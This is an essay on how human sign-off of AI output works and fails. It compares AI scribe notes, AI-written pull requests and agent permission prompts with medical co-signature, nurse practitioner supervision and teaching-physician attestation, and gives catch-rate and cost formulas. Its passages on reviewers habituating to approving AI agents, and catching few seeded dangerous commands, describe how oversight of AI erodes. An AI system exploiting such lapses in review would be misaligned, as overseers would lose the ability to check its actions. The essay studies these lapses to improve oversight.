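# Human Sign-Off on AI Work: What Medical Co-Signatures, Double Reading and Electronic Records Show, and Who Should Be Liable

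## What a signature on someone else's work is meant to do

Human sign-off on AI work means that a named person approves what an AI system has produced before anyone uses it. Laws, employers and professional bodies often require it. Medicine has had similar arrangements for much longer. Senior doctors sign for what junior doctors write, and hospitals record who signed what and when. Those records help show whether a signature reflects a real check or is only a formality.

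In a now ordinary case, a cardiologist talks with a patient while a phone records the conversation. Software called an AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the recording within about a minute, and the cardiologist signs it. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe this routine at their hospital in Amsterdam. Their scribe once turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. Another draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer.

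Anyone who reads those lines will spot the mistakes, but Meijer and de Jong, both clinicians, frankly admit that specialists already tended to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan before AI arrived. They found this habit unsafe with AI drafts because the errors are of a kind that nobody expects. A tired junior doctor may get a dose wrong but will not write "plant care". Meijer and de Jong are describing their own experience and give no count.

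Suppose a family doctor opens the note six weeks later and finds the cardiologist's name, a date and a time. The family doctor can conclude that the cardiologist signed the note and will have to answer for it. Most readers would also assume that the cardiologist read the note, but the signature looks the same whether or not the cardiologist did.

### Identity, check and responsibility

A signature on someone else's work is meant to identify a person, certify that the person made a check, and fix who answers for the result. Signatures did not traditionally imply a check. The United Nations' *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce*, a study of signature law across countries, lists the main functions of a signature on paper as identifying the signatory, proving that person's own involvement in the signing, and associating the person with the content. People can sign to associate themselves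 with a text that someone else wrote, and none of these functions requires them to have verified it.

The word "attestation" has a similar history. In the older legal sense, a witness attests by watching someone sign and then signing too, without vouching for the truth of the document. In medicine, an attestation is usually a signed statement that the signer did something specific, such as seeing the patient or reading the note. That is a much stronger claim, and a reader who sees only the word "attested" may not know which claim the signer made.

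US hospital rules explicitly require authors to check their entries in medical records. In *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public Medicare insurance scheme, sets out what inspectors should look for. A hospital must be able to establish who wrote each entry, and must make each author take a specific action to verify that the entry is their own or their responsibility, and that it is accurate. Doctors may not authenticate an entry that they cannot yet review, for instance because nobody has transcribed it, and a hospital may not treat a failure to object within a set time as approval. Either practice would leave a name on the record and someone to blame without any check of the entry.

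CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature more loosely, as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", so a signature may mean only that a doctor knows of a note, not that they approve it. The US rule on electronic records in food and drug regulation, *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, is more specific. It requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The reader then knows what the signer claimed, but not whether the claim is true, because the computer will print "reviewed by" even if the signer read nothing.

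So the check can fail while the signature still does its other two jobs. If the cardiologist clicks "sign" without looking at the medication list, the login still identifies the right person, and the cardiologist is still answerable. Doctors Manitoba, which represents physicians in that Canadian province, reminds its members that their duty is the same whether they, an AI scribe or a human assistant wrote the first draft. McDonald (2026), in *Lost in 'transcription'*, an article for an Australian doctors' indemnity insurer, goes further and says that entering an AI-drafted note in the patient's record counts as reviewing and approving it. That presumption is useful to an insurer or a court that needs to hold someone to account, but it gives the family doctor choosing a dose no evidence that anyone checked the last one.

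Being answerable is also different from having to pay compensation. An employer or supervisor may owe compensation for harm done by someone working under them (vicarious liability), and a manufacturer may owe it for harm caused by a defective product (product liability).

### The vocabulary of second signatures

The signer is the person whose formal approval a rule requires before anyone uses work done by another person or an AI. A co-signature, or countersignature, is a second person's signature on work that someone else did. Double reading requires more than a second signature, because two readers interpret the same medical image. A reading counts as independent only if the reader does not know what the other reader or the AI concluded. A co-signer normally starts from a finished text, and if a machine wrote it, the co-signer is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's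 suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

An audit log is a computer system's time-stamped record of who opened, changed and signed what. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" in the electronic records it covers. A log might show that a doctor signed a note eleven seconds after opening it, but it can't show what the doctor noticed in that time.

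Rubber-stamping here means approving work without a review that could have found an error, whatever the signer's attitude. Hospitals once used actual rubber stamps, and in 2009 CMS still let them authenticate entries this way, provided that only the person named on the stamp used it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for large language models (the systems behind chatbots), similarly distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review. It objects that writers who invoke human oversight tend not to specify who reviews the work, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

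### Where people now sign for AI

That vagueness matters more as approving AI work becomes common. About 20% of Manitoba's physicians routinely use AI scribes, up from 6% two years earlier, according to Doctors Manitoba's annual survey. Clinicians also approve AI-drafted replies to patients, and radiologists sign image readings made with AI. Insurance staff approve decisions that software has prepared, and lawyers sign filings that a chatbot helped write.

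Software companies may have gone furthest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that was keen on AI, from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there propose code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The share that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat. Perhaps the silent approvals did no harm, or perhaps reversals are too crude a measure to detect the harm.

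AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands themselves, may ask for another kind of approval, which is permission at each step. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic, which makes the agent, sees this as a hint that review has become habitual, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

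### How a review comes to be empty

Some signers review little of the work before they sign it. A commentator in ICD10monitor's *Admission Order Regulation Change Brings Relief*, a trade article on hospital billing, remarks that physicians take legal responsibility for the orders they authenticate but rarely review every order in the inbox first. That is one person's impression, though it fits what the Amsterdam cardiologists say about their own habits. The Mississippi Optometric Association (2023) warns members that Medicare will not accept notes marked "Signed but not read". Signers who used that phrase put their names to the notes and made themselves answerable for them, but were honest that they had not checked them.

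*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes the rational response even for someone who means to be careful. The workflow can also make review shallow if reviewers have too little to look at, are brought in too late, or have no authority to stop anything.

Other reviews start out careful but become less so as people grow used to clicking "approve", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in public software projects. It examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had done at least ten, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first tenth of reviews and the last, comments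 on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the team attributes mostly to queues. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But reviewers would also approve more code and find less to comment on if the agents' code had improved. The study did not measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show whether scrutiny fell.

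A test with known errors avoids this difficulty. Anthropic ran one that put dangerous commands among the permission prompts shown to testers. According to the software website Hyrax, the testers blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the test to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic classifier. Still, a fall in the share of known dangers that people block is much better evidence that review is getting worse than a rise in approvals is. The 17% figure also suggests that review was cursory even early in the session.

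In the last kind of empty review, the reviewer makes an earnest effort but cannot find the error. Missing information is the clearest example. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that if a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it, and careful reading will not help much because the note does not show what was left out. The doctor who held the consultation might remember the symptom, but a supervisor who was not in the room could read every line twice and still miss the omission.

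Reading a note before signing it is still useful. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, since the reader has to recognise what is absent. A diligent signer can therefore be good at catching wrong words but nearly useless at catching omissions, for which the approval is a rubber stamp in the sense defined above, however long the signer spent. Telling this signer to concentrate harder would achieve little. A recording of the visit might help, but it would make no difference to a signer who never opens the note.

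### How many errors pass

The damage from a weak review depends on how much work goes through it. Suppose that an AI system produces N outputs, that a share p of them contain an error, and that the signer's catch rate, the share of erroneous outputs that the signer corrects or rejects, is s. The number of errors that pass is then

N × p × (1 − s)

With 10,000 outputs and an error share of 2%, there are 200 errors. A signer who catches 30% of them lets 140 pass, and one who catches 90% lets 20 pass, but their signatures are equally valid. The formula counts each error as one, whether it is a wrong dose or a wrong appointment date.

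The total number of errors that get through can rise even as AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where mistakes are costly, describes a hypothetical agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Applied to the figures above, 30,000 outputs with 1% errors contain 300 errors, and a signer who still catches 30% lets 210 pass instead of 140. To keep the number at 140, the signer would have to catch 53% of the errors while reading three times as much. The catch rate might well fall instead, because human inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, as *Flow-by-Flow* also notes.

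Organisations seldom know their catch rate. What they can easily count is the override rate, the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the signer changes or rejects. It is tempting to use one as a stand-in for the other, but two signers with identical override rates can differ enormously in what they let through:

| Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong | Signer A | Signer B |
|---|---|---|
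| Wrong outputs changed or rejected | 180 | 60 |
| Correct outputs changed or rejected | 60 | 180 |
| Override rate | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 140 |

Signer B changes as many outputs as Signer A, but most of the outputs B changes were already right. The override rate equals p × s + (1 − p) × f, where f is the share of correct outputs that the signer changes. A manager who sees only the override rate can't work out p, s or f from it. A falling rate could mean that the AI improved, that the signer stopped needlessly rewording good drafts, or that the signer stopped reading. A single figure is just as ambiguous. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited, which could mean that those drafts were good or that the physicians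 didn't read them.

When the share of wrong outputs is known, the override rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors a signer catches. A signer who overrides 1% of outputs when 2% are wrong cannot be catching more than half of the errors. The override rate doesn't give a useful minimum, because all of Signer B's 240 changes could have been to correct outputs, for a catch rate of zero.

Measuring the catch rate requires a set of outputs whose errors are already known. One way to get it is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real work to test whether reviewers find them. Anthropic's figures show how far apart the approval rate and the catch rate can be. Hyrax reports that people in the test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, although the 97% approval rate had looked compatible with users approving safe commands and stopping dangerous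 ones.

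## Decide which work needs a human signature

The simplest approval rule is to have a person sign everything an AI system produces, but it also takes signers the most time. US states have long faced a similar choice with physician assistants (PAs) and nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Many states require a physician to supervise these clinicians or review some of their charts. Others have dropped the requirement, and economists have studied the effects.

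### What states make physicians review

Missouri requires nurse practitioners to submit at least 10% of their charts to a collaborating physician for review, according to the statute text reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack. Zivian Health's *Nurse Practitioner Collaboration Requirements in Missouri*, a commercial guide, adds that the review is due every 14 days and that the share rises to 20% for charts involving controlled substances. Nurse practitioners need a collaborating physician for their whole career, according to the American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025).

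New York requires the physician to review patient records at least every three months, but the New York State Education Department explains that the law doesn't specify how many charts. The physician and nurse practitioner decide the number based on the nurse practitioner's experience, the patients and the setting, and the statute doesn't prevent them from choosing two charts a quarter. Older guidance from the department, *Clarifying Information for Nurse Practitioners and Collaborating Physicians About Patient Records Review*, does warn that the adequacy of the review may come up in disciplinary or malpractice cases.

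A New York nurse practitioner no longer needs the agreement after 3,600 hours of practice, roughly two years of full-time work. That exemption was due to expire in July 2026, but the state extended it to July 2030 (Varel, 2026, *New York Extends Independent Practice Authority for Nurse Practitioners Through 2030*).

Most states let the workplace decide whether a PA's charts need a co-signature. *Chart Cosignature*, a 2019 statement by the American Academy of PAs, says that most states require none and that a few require one on a small share of charts, typically 10%. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, lets each hospital define which entries need a countersignature.

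States are requiring less supervision of nurse practitioners. By July 2026, 27 states and Washington, D.C., let them practice without a physician's oversight, which is called full practice authority, according to *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026). Wisconsin began accepting applications for independent practice that September. Medicare's billing rules may still require a physician there, according to *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026).

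Under the Missouri and New York rules, a physician may review the chart days or months after the patient took the drug. That makes chart review closer to an audit than to sign-off. It can improve later prescriptions, but it often comes too late to change the one under review.

### The case for supervision and the case against it

Physicians' organisations cite training and safety when they argue for physician oversight. The American Medical Association (AMA) opposed a Kansas bill because it would let nurses provide care "without any physician collaboration or oversight", and the American Academy of Family Physicians has written that nurses in these roles lack the medical education to coordinate all of a patient's care. *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2023) quotes letters from both organisations. Physicians do train for longer. After a first degree,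 they spend four years in medical school and three to seven in residency. Nurse practitioners need a master's degree of one or two years or a doctorate of three or four, and they don't have to complete a residency.

The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) wants limits on how many PAs one emergency physician must supervise at a time, to prevent poor care, mistakes that lead to malpractice claims, and burnout. It counts 39 states with such limits and puts the average at four PAs per physician.

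AAPA objects that co-signing orders leaves physicians less time for patients, and that a fixed rule stops a team from putting its effort where it would help most. The nurse practitioners' association cites forty years of research as evidence that its members' care is safe.

Supervision can also cost the supervised clinician money. WSB-TV's *Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down* (2026) reports that a new official reading of Georgia law forbids payment for a supervising doctor's services, and that nurse practitioners say clinics might close as a result. New York allows a nurse practitioner to pay a physician the fair market value of chart review, but not a percentage of the practice's income. That distinction makes sense for any approval rule, because signers who earn more when more work goes through have a reason not to delay or reject it.

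All these organisations represent members whose pay and workload depend on the answer. Results from states that changed their laws are better evidence than any of the organisations' statements.

### What happened when states removed supervision

McMichael, Safriet and Buerhaus (2017), in *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates*, studied malpractice payments from 1999 to 2012, when eight states moved to full independence for nurse practitioners. They used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. In states that had not reformed their malpractice law, there were about 13 payments a year per 1,000 physicians where the law required full supervision of nurse practitioners and about 9, or 31% fewer, where nurse practitioners were independent.

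The likely reason is that a patient injured by a supervised nurse practitioner can also sue the supervising physician, and a law that requires supervision makes the physician's control easier to prove. But the 31% does not hold in states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Payments there were 11% below the same baseline with supervision and 6% below it without, so independence brought no reduction. McMichael and colleagues state that they draw no conclusions about the quality of care, and they did not analyse payments made for nurse practitioners themselves.

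Markowitz and Smith used the same register for 1998 to 2019, when twenty states switched to independence. Their method, called ratio-in-ratios, compares the proportional change in payouts in states that switched with the change in states that kept supervision. Suppose that payouts fell to 72% of their earlier level in the states that switched and to 90% in the others. Dividing 0.72 by 0.90 gives 0.80, so the estimated effect of the switch is a 20% fall. The model also adjusts for income, poverty, unemployment and changes in malpractice law. It relies on the assumption that payouts in both groups of states would otherwise have moved in proportion, and their checks supported this. As a further test, they looked at registered nurses, whom these laws do not affect, and found no change.

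After the switch, estimated payouts for nurse practitioners were 16% to 22% lower, though the difference could be chance. Payouts for physicians fell by 21% to 24%. Markowitz and Smith also examined adverse actions against licences, which the register covers for nurse practitioners from 2010. They found no significant increase in actions for unsafe care or improper prescribing. Regulatory violations, such as poor record-keeping or working beyond the permitted scope, appeared to rise by 56% among nurse practitioners, but the result was only weakly significant and largely disappeared when they examined it year by year.

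These results count against the claim that removing supervision causes a large increase in serious harm. They can't rule out a modest increase, because payouts for nurse practitioners are rare. The average state had about three a year, and 30% of the state-years had none.

Shared liability probably does not explain all of the fall in physicians' payouts. The fall was between 36 and 41 payouts per state per year, more than ten times the usual number of payouts for nurse practitioners. Markowitz and Smith cite research on internal medicine in which failure to monitor a subordinate, such as a nurse, accounted for 13.5% of paid claims. Even if every such claim had vanished, physicians' payouts would have fallen by less than 21%. Markowitz and Smith suggest a change in the mix of patients whom physicians saw as one possible further cause.

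In *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, Ahn (2025) found less reassuring signs in a national household survey. After states ended supervision, patients with three or more chronic conditions went to nurse practitioners more and to primary care physicians less. Clinicians diagnosed more chronic disease, which might mean better detection or overdiagnosis. People rated their own health slightly lower, and emergency visits rose among the highest-risk patients, although hospital stays did not. A count of malpractice payouts would miss these outcomes unless a patient sued and won money.

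Limits on how many nurse practitioners a physician may oversee have been studied less. Smith and Markowitz (2025), in *Nurse practitioner oversight ratios and labor market outcomes*, looked at New York, Nevada and Pennsylvania, which removed their limits. They compared each state mainly with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states built to match it before the change. Removing the limits had little effect on the supply of nurse practitioners, and in New York it had no effect on their wages or hours, perhaps because few physicians had been at the limit. The study did not measure safety, so it doesn't show whether ACEP is right that overstretched supervisors miss mistakes.

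### Nurse practitioners compared with emergency physicians

The AMA's favourite evidence comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US government's health system for veterans. In December 2016, the VHA began letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026) analysed 1.1 million visits to 44 VHA emergency departments in the three years after the change.

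Nurse practitioners saw healthier patients, so a simple comparison would have made their results look better than they were. Chan and Chen therefore used the staff rota. Departments set their schedules well in advance, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty the day a patient arrives is close to random once the researchers account for the department and the time. Patients who came on days with more nurse practitioners were more likely to see one, but were otherwise much like other patients.

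Treatment by a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 11% and raised its cost by 7%. The rate of preventable hospitalisation within 30 days, a common measure of the quality of care, was 20% higher. An early draft by Chan and Chen gives an average rate of 1.2%, so the increase is roughly one extra hospitalisation for every 400 patients. They found no statistically significant difference in deaths.

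That is a meaningful gap, and the method is stronger than a comparison of states. But the study compared physicians with nurse practitioners who needed nobody's approval, so it cannot show whether a co-signature helps. Testing that would require another group of nurse practitioners whose work a physician had to approve. The AMA praises the study for measuring care without any physician involvement, which also means it cannot show how much a supervisor would have caught. In Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an AMA news article, Chan listed whether "collaboration or supervision helps" among the things he would still like to see studied.

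The same confusion can easily arise with AI. A trial showing that AI drafts contain more errors than doctors' drafts would be a reason to consider a review, but it would not show that the reviewer can find the errors.

The studies of state laws have a different weakness, because these laws bundle signatures with other kinds of supervision. New York's agreements cover referrals, emergency absences and treatment protocols as well as chart review. The New York State Senate's *Definition of practice of nursing* (2024) gives the physician the final say if the physician and nurse practitioner disagree about a patient and their agreement doesn't cover it. It also bars a physician from having agreements with more than four nurse practitioners who work elsewhere. When a state drops all these requirements at once, nobody can tell which ones mattered. Some employers may also keep reviewing charts after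 the law stops requiring it.

Malpractice payouts are a weak proxy for harm because many patients harmed by negligence never claim, and McMichael and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting loopholes keep about 20% of payments out of the register. So the evidence gives little support for making a physician review a fixed share of everyone's charts indefinitely, but it doesn't show that careful review of well-chosen work is useless.

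### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to require a signature depends on how much harm the review prevents and what it costs. The previous section used p for the share of outputs that contain an error and s for the signer's catch rate. The chance that reviewing one output will catch an error is then p × s. If L is the harm avoided each time the signer catches an error, and c is the cost of one review, the review pays when

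p × s × L > c

The formula leaves out the number of outputs because each additional one brings the same expected benefit and the same cost. The number matters only if it changes one of the other quantities, for instance by tiring the signer and lowering s.

Suppose 2% of an AI system's drafts contain an error, and each review costs $10 because it takes three minutes from someone paid $200 an hour. If the signer catches 30% of the errors and each catch avoids $500 of harm, the average review prevents 0.02 × 0.30 × $500, or $3, of harm, which is less than it costs. If the signer catches 90% of the errors and each catch avoids $1,000 of harm, the average review prevents $18 of harm, which is more than it costs.

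| Catch rate | Harm avoided per caught error | Value of one review | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $500 | $3 | No |
| 90% | $500 | $9 | No |
| 30% | $1,000 | $6 | No |
| 90% | $1,000 | $18 | Yes |

In this example, a review is worth its cost only if the signer catches enough errors and those errors are expensive enough. The break-even catch rate is the cost of the review divided by p × L. It is 50% for drafts where a caught error saves $1,000 and 100% for drafts where it saves $500. Even a signer who caught every error would only break even on the $500 drafts, so spending money to train signers for them would add to the waste.

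McMichael and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain how the threat of a lawsuit encourages care. In their example, a clinician has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of harm and can spend $500 to learn a technique that cuts the chance to 5%. The technique reduces the expected harm from $1,000 to $500, so its benefit equals its cost. The clinician will make this calculation only if they have to pay for the harm themselves, which is one reason the division of liability between signer, employer and developer matters.

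Of the four quantities, L is probably the hardest to estimate. Average malpractice payouts would overstate it, because they cover only cases that ended in a payment, and most errors in a note injure nobody. Markowitz and Smith report that the average payment for a physician in 2019 was $111,313 for a minor temporary injury and $506,320 for a significant permanent one. If one error in a thousand led to a $500,000 injury and the rest did no harm, L would be $500. L should also exclude harm that someone else, such as a pharmacist querying the dose, would have prevented. It shrinks if the review comes late, as it may when a physician reads charts once a quarter.

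A review uses the signer's paid time, can keep the signer from seeing patients, which is AAPA's complaint, and may cause harm through delay. Signers can also make outputs worse. Signer B in the previous section changed 180 correct outputs out of 10,000. If each unnecessary change did $50 of damage, that would add an average of 90 cents to the cost of each review.

The formula leaves out how a second signature affects the person doing the original work. Someone who expects a second reader may take more care, or may leave the checking to that reader. Markowitz and Smith suggest that nurse practitioners may become more careful when they alone would face a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't make an AI system more careful, but the staff who write its instructions and test it might well relax if they know that a doctor signs everything.

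### Harm that cannot be undone

Checks for reversible mistakes can often wait. If an AI scheduling system books the wrong day, the patient phones and the clinic changes the appointment, so checking every booking beforehand would save very little. Nobody can undo an operation on the wrong kidney, so work like that has to be checked first, and L is the whole loss.

High stakes can justify reviewing work that is almost always right. Suppose a review costs $10, and one output in 10,000 contains an error that does $1 million of harm. The review is worth $50 if the signer catches half of these errors, but only $5 if the signer catches one in twenty. People often respond to frightening risks by adding a signature, but a signer who can't find the error provides almost no protection, and the signature may even do damage if it persuades others to stop looking. High-stakes work with errors that a signer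 can't find needs a better check, or a person who does it from the start.

A short run of good results is also poor evidence that irreversible errors are too rare to worry about. A system that makes a fatal error once in every 1,000 outputs has about a 5% chance of producing 3,000 outputs without one. If each error causes a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $1,000 per output, even while the system's record is perfect. Until the record is much longer, it is safer to assume the highest error rate that the record doesn't rule out.

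The formula also treats one death as equivalent to a large enough number of small inconveniences. Many people would reject that, and an organisation may reasonably insist on reviewing potentially fatal decisions even when the formula doesn't justify it. It should still require a catch rate high enough to make the review worthwhile.

### Alternatives to signing everything

The most obvious alternative is to review by risk. Missouri does this crudely by doubling the share of charts that must be reviewed when they involve controlled substances. Chan and Chen found that the gap between nurse practitioners and physicians in length of stay and cost was smaller for patients with less severe and complicated conditions, which suggests concentrating supervision on the difficult cases. They also found that performance varied more within each profession than between the two. In 38% of random pairs, the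 nurse practitioner did better than the physician. A rule based on job title therefore puts many capable nurse practitioners under review and exempts weaker physicians. A rule that covers "all AI output" has the same fault, since it requires the same review for a reminder to bring an insurance card as for a change of dose.

New York's 3,600-hour rule bases review on experience. Chan and Chen have suggestive evidence that this is reasonable, because some of the differences narrowed among clinicians who had seen more patients. Experience is a less dependable guide with AI, because a software update can change a system's error rate overnight, while a nurse practitioner stays competent from one month to the next. The count should therefore start again with each new version of an AI system and each new kind of task.

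AAPA prefers to let the team decide when a physician should review a PA's work. A PA with a complex patient might ask a physician to read the note, or a physician who has just joined might review some charts until comfortable. Review on request works only if the person doing the work recognises a hard case. AI drafts can be fluent and wrong with no sign of difficulty, so somebody else has to decide in advance which drafts need review, such as those involving any new drug or any patient under two.

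For routine work, reviewing a sample may be enough to show whether the error rate is rising, but errors outside the sample remain. An automatic check can cover every draft. Suppose that software comparing each dose with the medication list catches the same 30% of errors as the weak signer above. It prevents the same $3 of harm per draft, but costs 10 cents instead of $10. Adding a human reviewer afterwards is then worth less, because fewer errors remain. If those errors are no harder to spot, the signer who catches 90% of errors and saves $1,000 per error caught is worth $12.60 per review instead of $18. That still exceeds the $10 cost of the review, but by $2.60 instead of $8.

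Some work will go out with no human review. Where the law allows, it should also go out without a clinician's name on it, so that the next doctor to open the record doesn't assume somebody checked it.

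## Write down exactly what the signature certifies

After deciding which work needs a signature, an organisation has to decide what the signer is claiming. Medicare has had to spell this out because it pays based on that claim. In US teaching hospitals, residents (doctors still training in a specialty) do much of the work. The teaching physician, the senior doctor who supervises them, may usually bill Medicare for a visit only after taking part in it. An auditor checking whether that happened has little evidence except the notes.

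### What the teaching physician must do and record

Under the current regulation in the eCFR, Medicare pays only if the teaching physician is present during the "key portion" of the service. For an ordinary visit, the physician must be there in person for the part that determines how much Medicare pays, although a live video link is enough at training sites outside metropolitan areas. Surgeons must be there for every critical part of an operation, but not for the opening and closing.

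The regulation makes an exception for simpler visits at certain clinics, where residents with more than six months' training may see patients alone. The teaching physician must oversee no more than four residents, have no other duties at the time, and review each patient's history, examination, diagnosis and tests with the resident during the visit or immediately after it. Few approval rules describe the review in this much detail. A hospital could adapt this rule to AI drafts by specifying which parts of the note to check, the deadline for checking them, and the maximum number of drafts one signer may handle.

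Until 2019, teaching physicians also had to record their own presence and their part in managing the patient, and a resident's note of these was not enough. CMS's *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students (Manual Update)* (2018), a revision of the manual for Medicare's claims contractors, accepts, for example, "I was present with the resident during the history and exam", followed by agreement with the resident's findings and plan. It rejects "Seen and agree", "Agree with above", "Patient seen and evaluated" and a signature alone, because a reader can't tell from them whether the physician was present, evaluated the patient or had any part in the plan.

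"Seen and agree" has no subject, so the resident might have been the one who saw the patient. Some physicians had the phrase on a rubber stamp. *Chart Auditors May See -- But Not Agree With -- "Seen and Agreed" Stamp*, an article from the US medical coders' association AAPC, reports a University of Pittsburgh physician educator's objection that the mark doesn't show who had access to the stamp or when they used it.

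According to AAPC, CMS listed the refused phrases in 2002, in the same document that told teaching physicians they need not repeat the resident's notes. About a year later, coders were complaining to AAPC that some physicians' additions had shrunk almost to the phrases on the list.

However, the accepted phrases aren't much harder to produce without doing the work. A physician can save "I saw and evaluated the patient" as a macro, a command that inserts preset text. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a Medicare contractor, allows this, but the record is insufficient if both the physician and the resident use only macros, so at least one of them has to write something about the specific patient.

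CMS's better examples contain a finding. In one, the physician agrees with the resident's note "except the heart murmur is louder" and orders an ultrasound of the heart. A physician who hadn't examined the patient would have to make up that finding, and the ultrasound might contradict it. For visits that a physician shares with a nurse practitioner or PA, BC Advantage (2019), a medical billing publication, warns that "I personally saw this patient and agree with existing plan" may not satisfy an auditor. It suggests recording that the cough is better, the breathing is still noisy, and the physician wants a chest X-ray.

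### From rewriting notes to verifying them

Before the 2018 revision, teaching physicians had to write up a visit again themselves even if a medical student had already written a note. Since then they have been able to verify the student's note instead, but they must still perform or repeat the physical examination and make the medical decisions.

A year later, CMS's *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019) went further by letting residents or nurses document that the teaching physician was present and took part, which the record must still show. It also removed the examples of accepted and refused wording from that part of the manual.

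The current regulation refers to a general provision on medical records, which ICD10monitor's *A Signature Argument* quotes. Under it, physicians "may review and verify (sign/date), rather than re-document" notes by other members of the team, including notes about the physician's own presence. So a resident can write that Dr Smith saw the patient, and Dr Smith can sign and date the note. David Glaser, the lawyer who wrote the article, stresses that the wording is "may", not "must". One of his clients was about to refund Medicare for the work of two clinicians who had left charts unsigned, and he advised that no refund was due. He still recommends signing everything, because auditors assume that Medicare requires it.

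A resident's statement that the physician was present is in one way better evidence than the physician's own, since it comes from a second person. But residents depend on these physicians for their training and may be reluctant to omit the statement when the physician was absent. The provision also describes verification only as a signature and a date, without specifying what the physician should check or what to check it against. When CMS removed a lot of pointless documentation, it also removed most of its guidance on what an honest attestation looks like.

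Many hospitals have kept the old standard. UBMD, the University at Buffalo's physicians' group, still tells its doctors that "Agree with the above" is unacceptable and that an electronic signature is not an attestation. Its doctors may use preset text only if they add something specific to that patient on that day. CodingIntel's *CMS policy update* also mentions groups that kept their earlier statements, and BC Advantage advises using a full attestation because private insurers may not have followed Medicare. A teaching physician's employer may therefore require stricter wording than Medicare does.

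### Signed notes that don't match what happened

*Questionable Hospital Chart Documentation Practices by Physicians* (Sharma, Kostis and colleagues, 2008) reports an anonymous postal survey that asked 1,126 randomly selected specialists in internal medicine in the northeastern United States about their own habits, and 43% replied. Of those who replied, 59% admitted to at least one of six questionable practices. Forty percent had recorded laboratory notes from information they had not obtained themselves, and 6% had written notes on patients they had not personally seen or examined.

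Physicians who had done these things may have been less likely to answer the survey, either because they tend to skip paperwork or because they didn't want to admit it. Even if none of the physicians who ignored the survey had done any of the six things, about a quarter of those approached had. When asked about colleagues, 22% of respondents reported notes on unseen patients. That is much higher than the 6% who reported writing such notes themselves, but several people may have had the same colleague in mind. The odds of a lapse were 71% higher among physicians who worked directly with residents or fellows, who have the most notes by other people to sign.

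Direct observation doesn't rely on doctors to admit what they did. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine emergency residents through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. The observers recorded the conversations and used checklists to note each step of the physical examination. The residents thought the study was about how they spent their time. The researchers then compared the recordings and checklists with the final notes, which both the resident and the attending physician (the senior doctor on the case) had signed.

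The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the notes listed as covered in questions about symptoms. The typical note listed 14 systems, but the typical conversation covered five. Part of the gap comes from a blanket statement, used in more than half of the notes, that all other systems were negative. Without those statements, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. For the physical examination, the observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems they could have verified.

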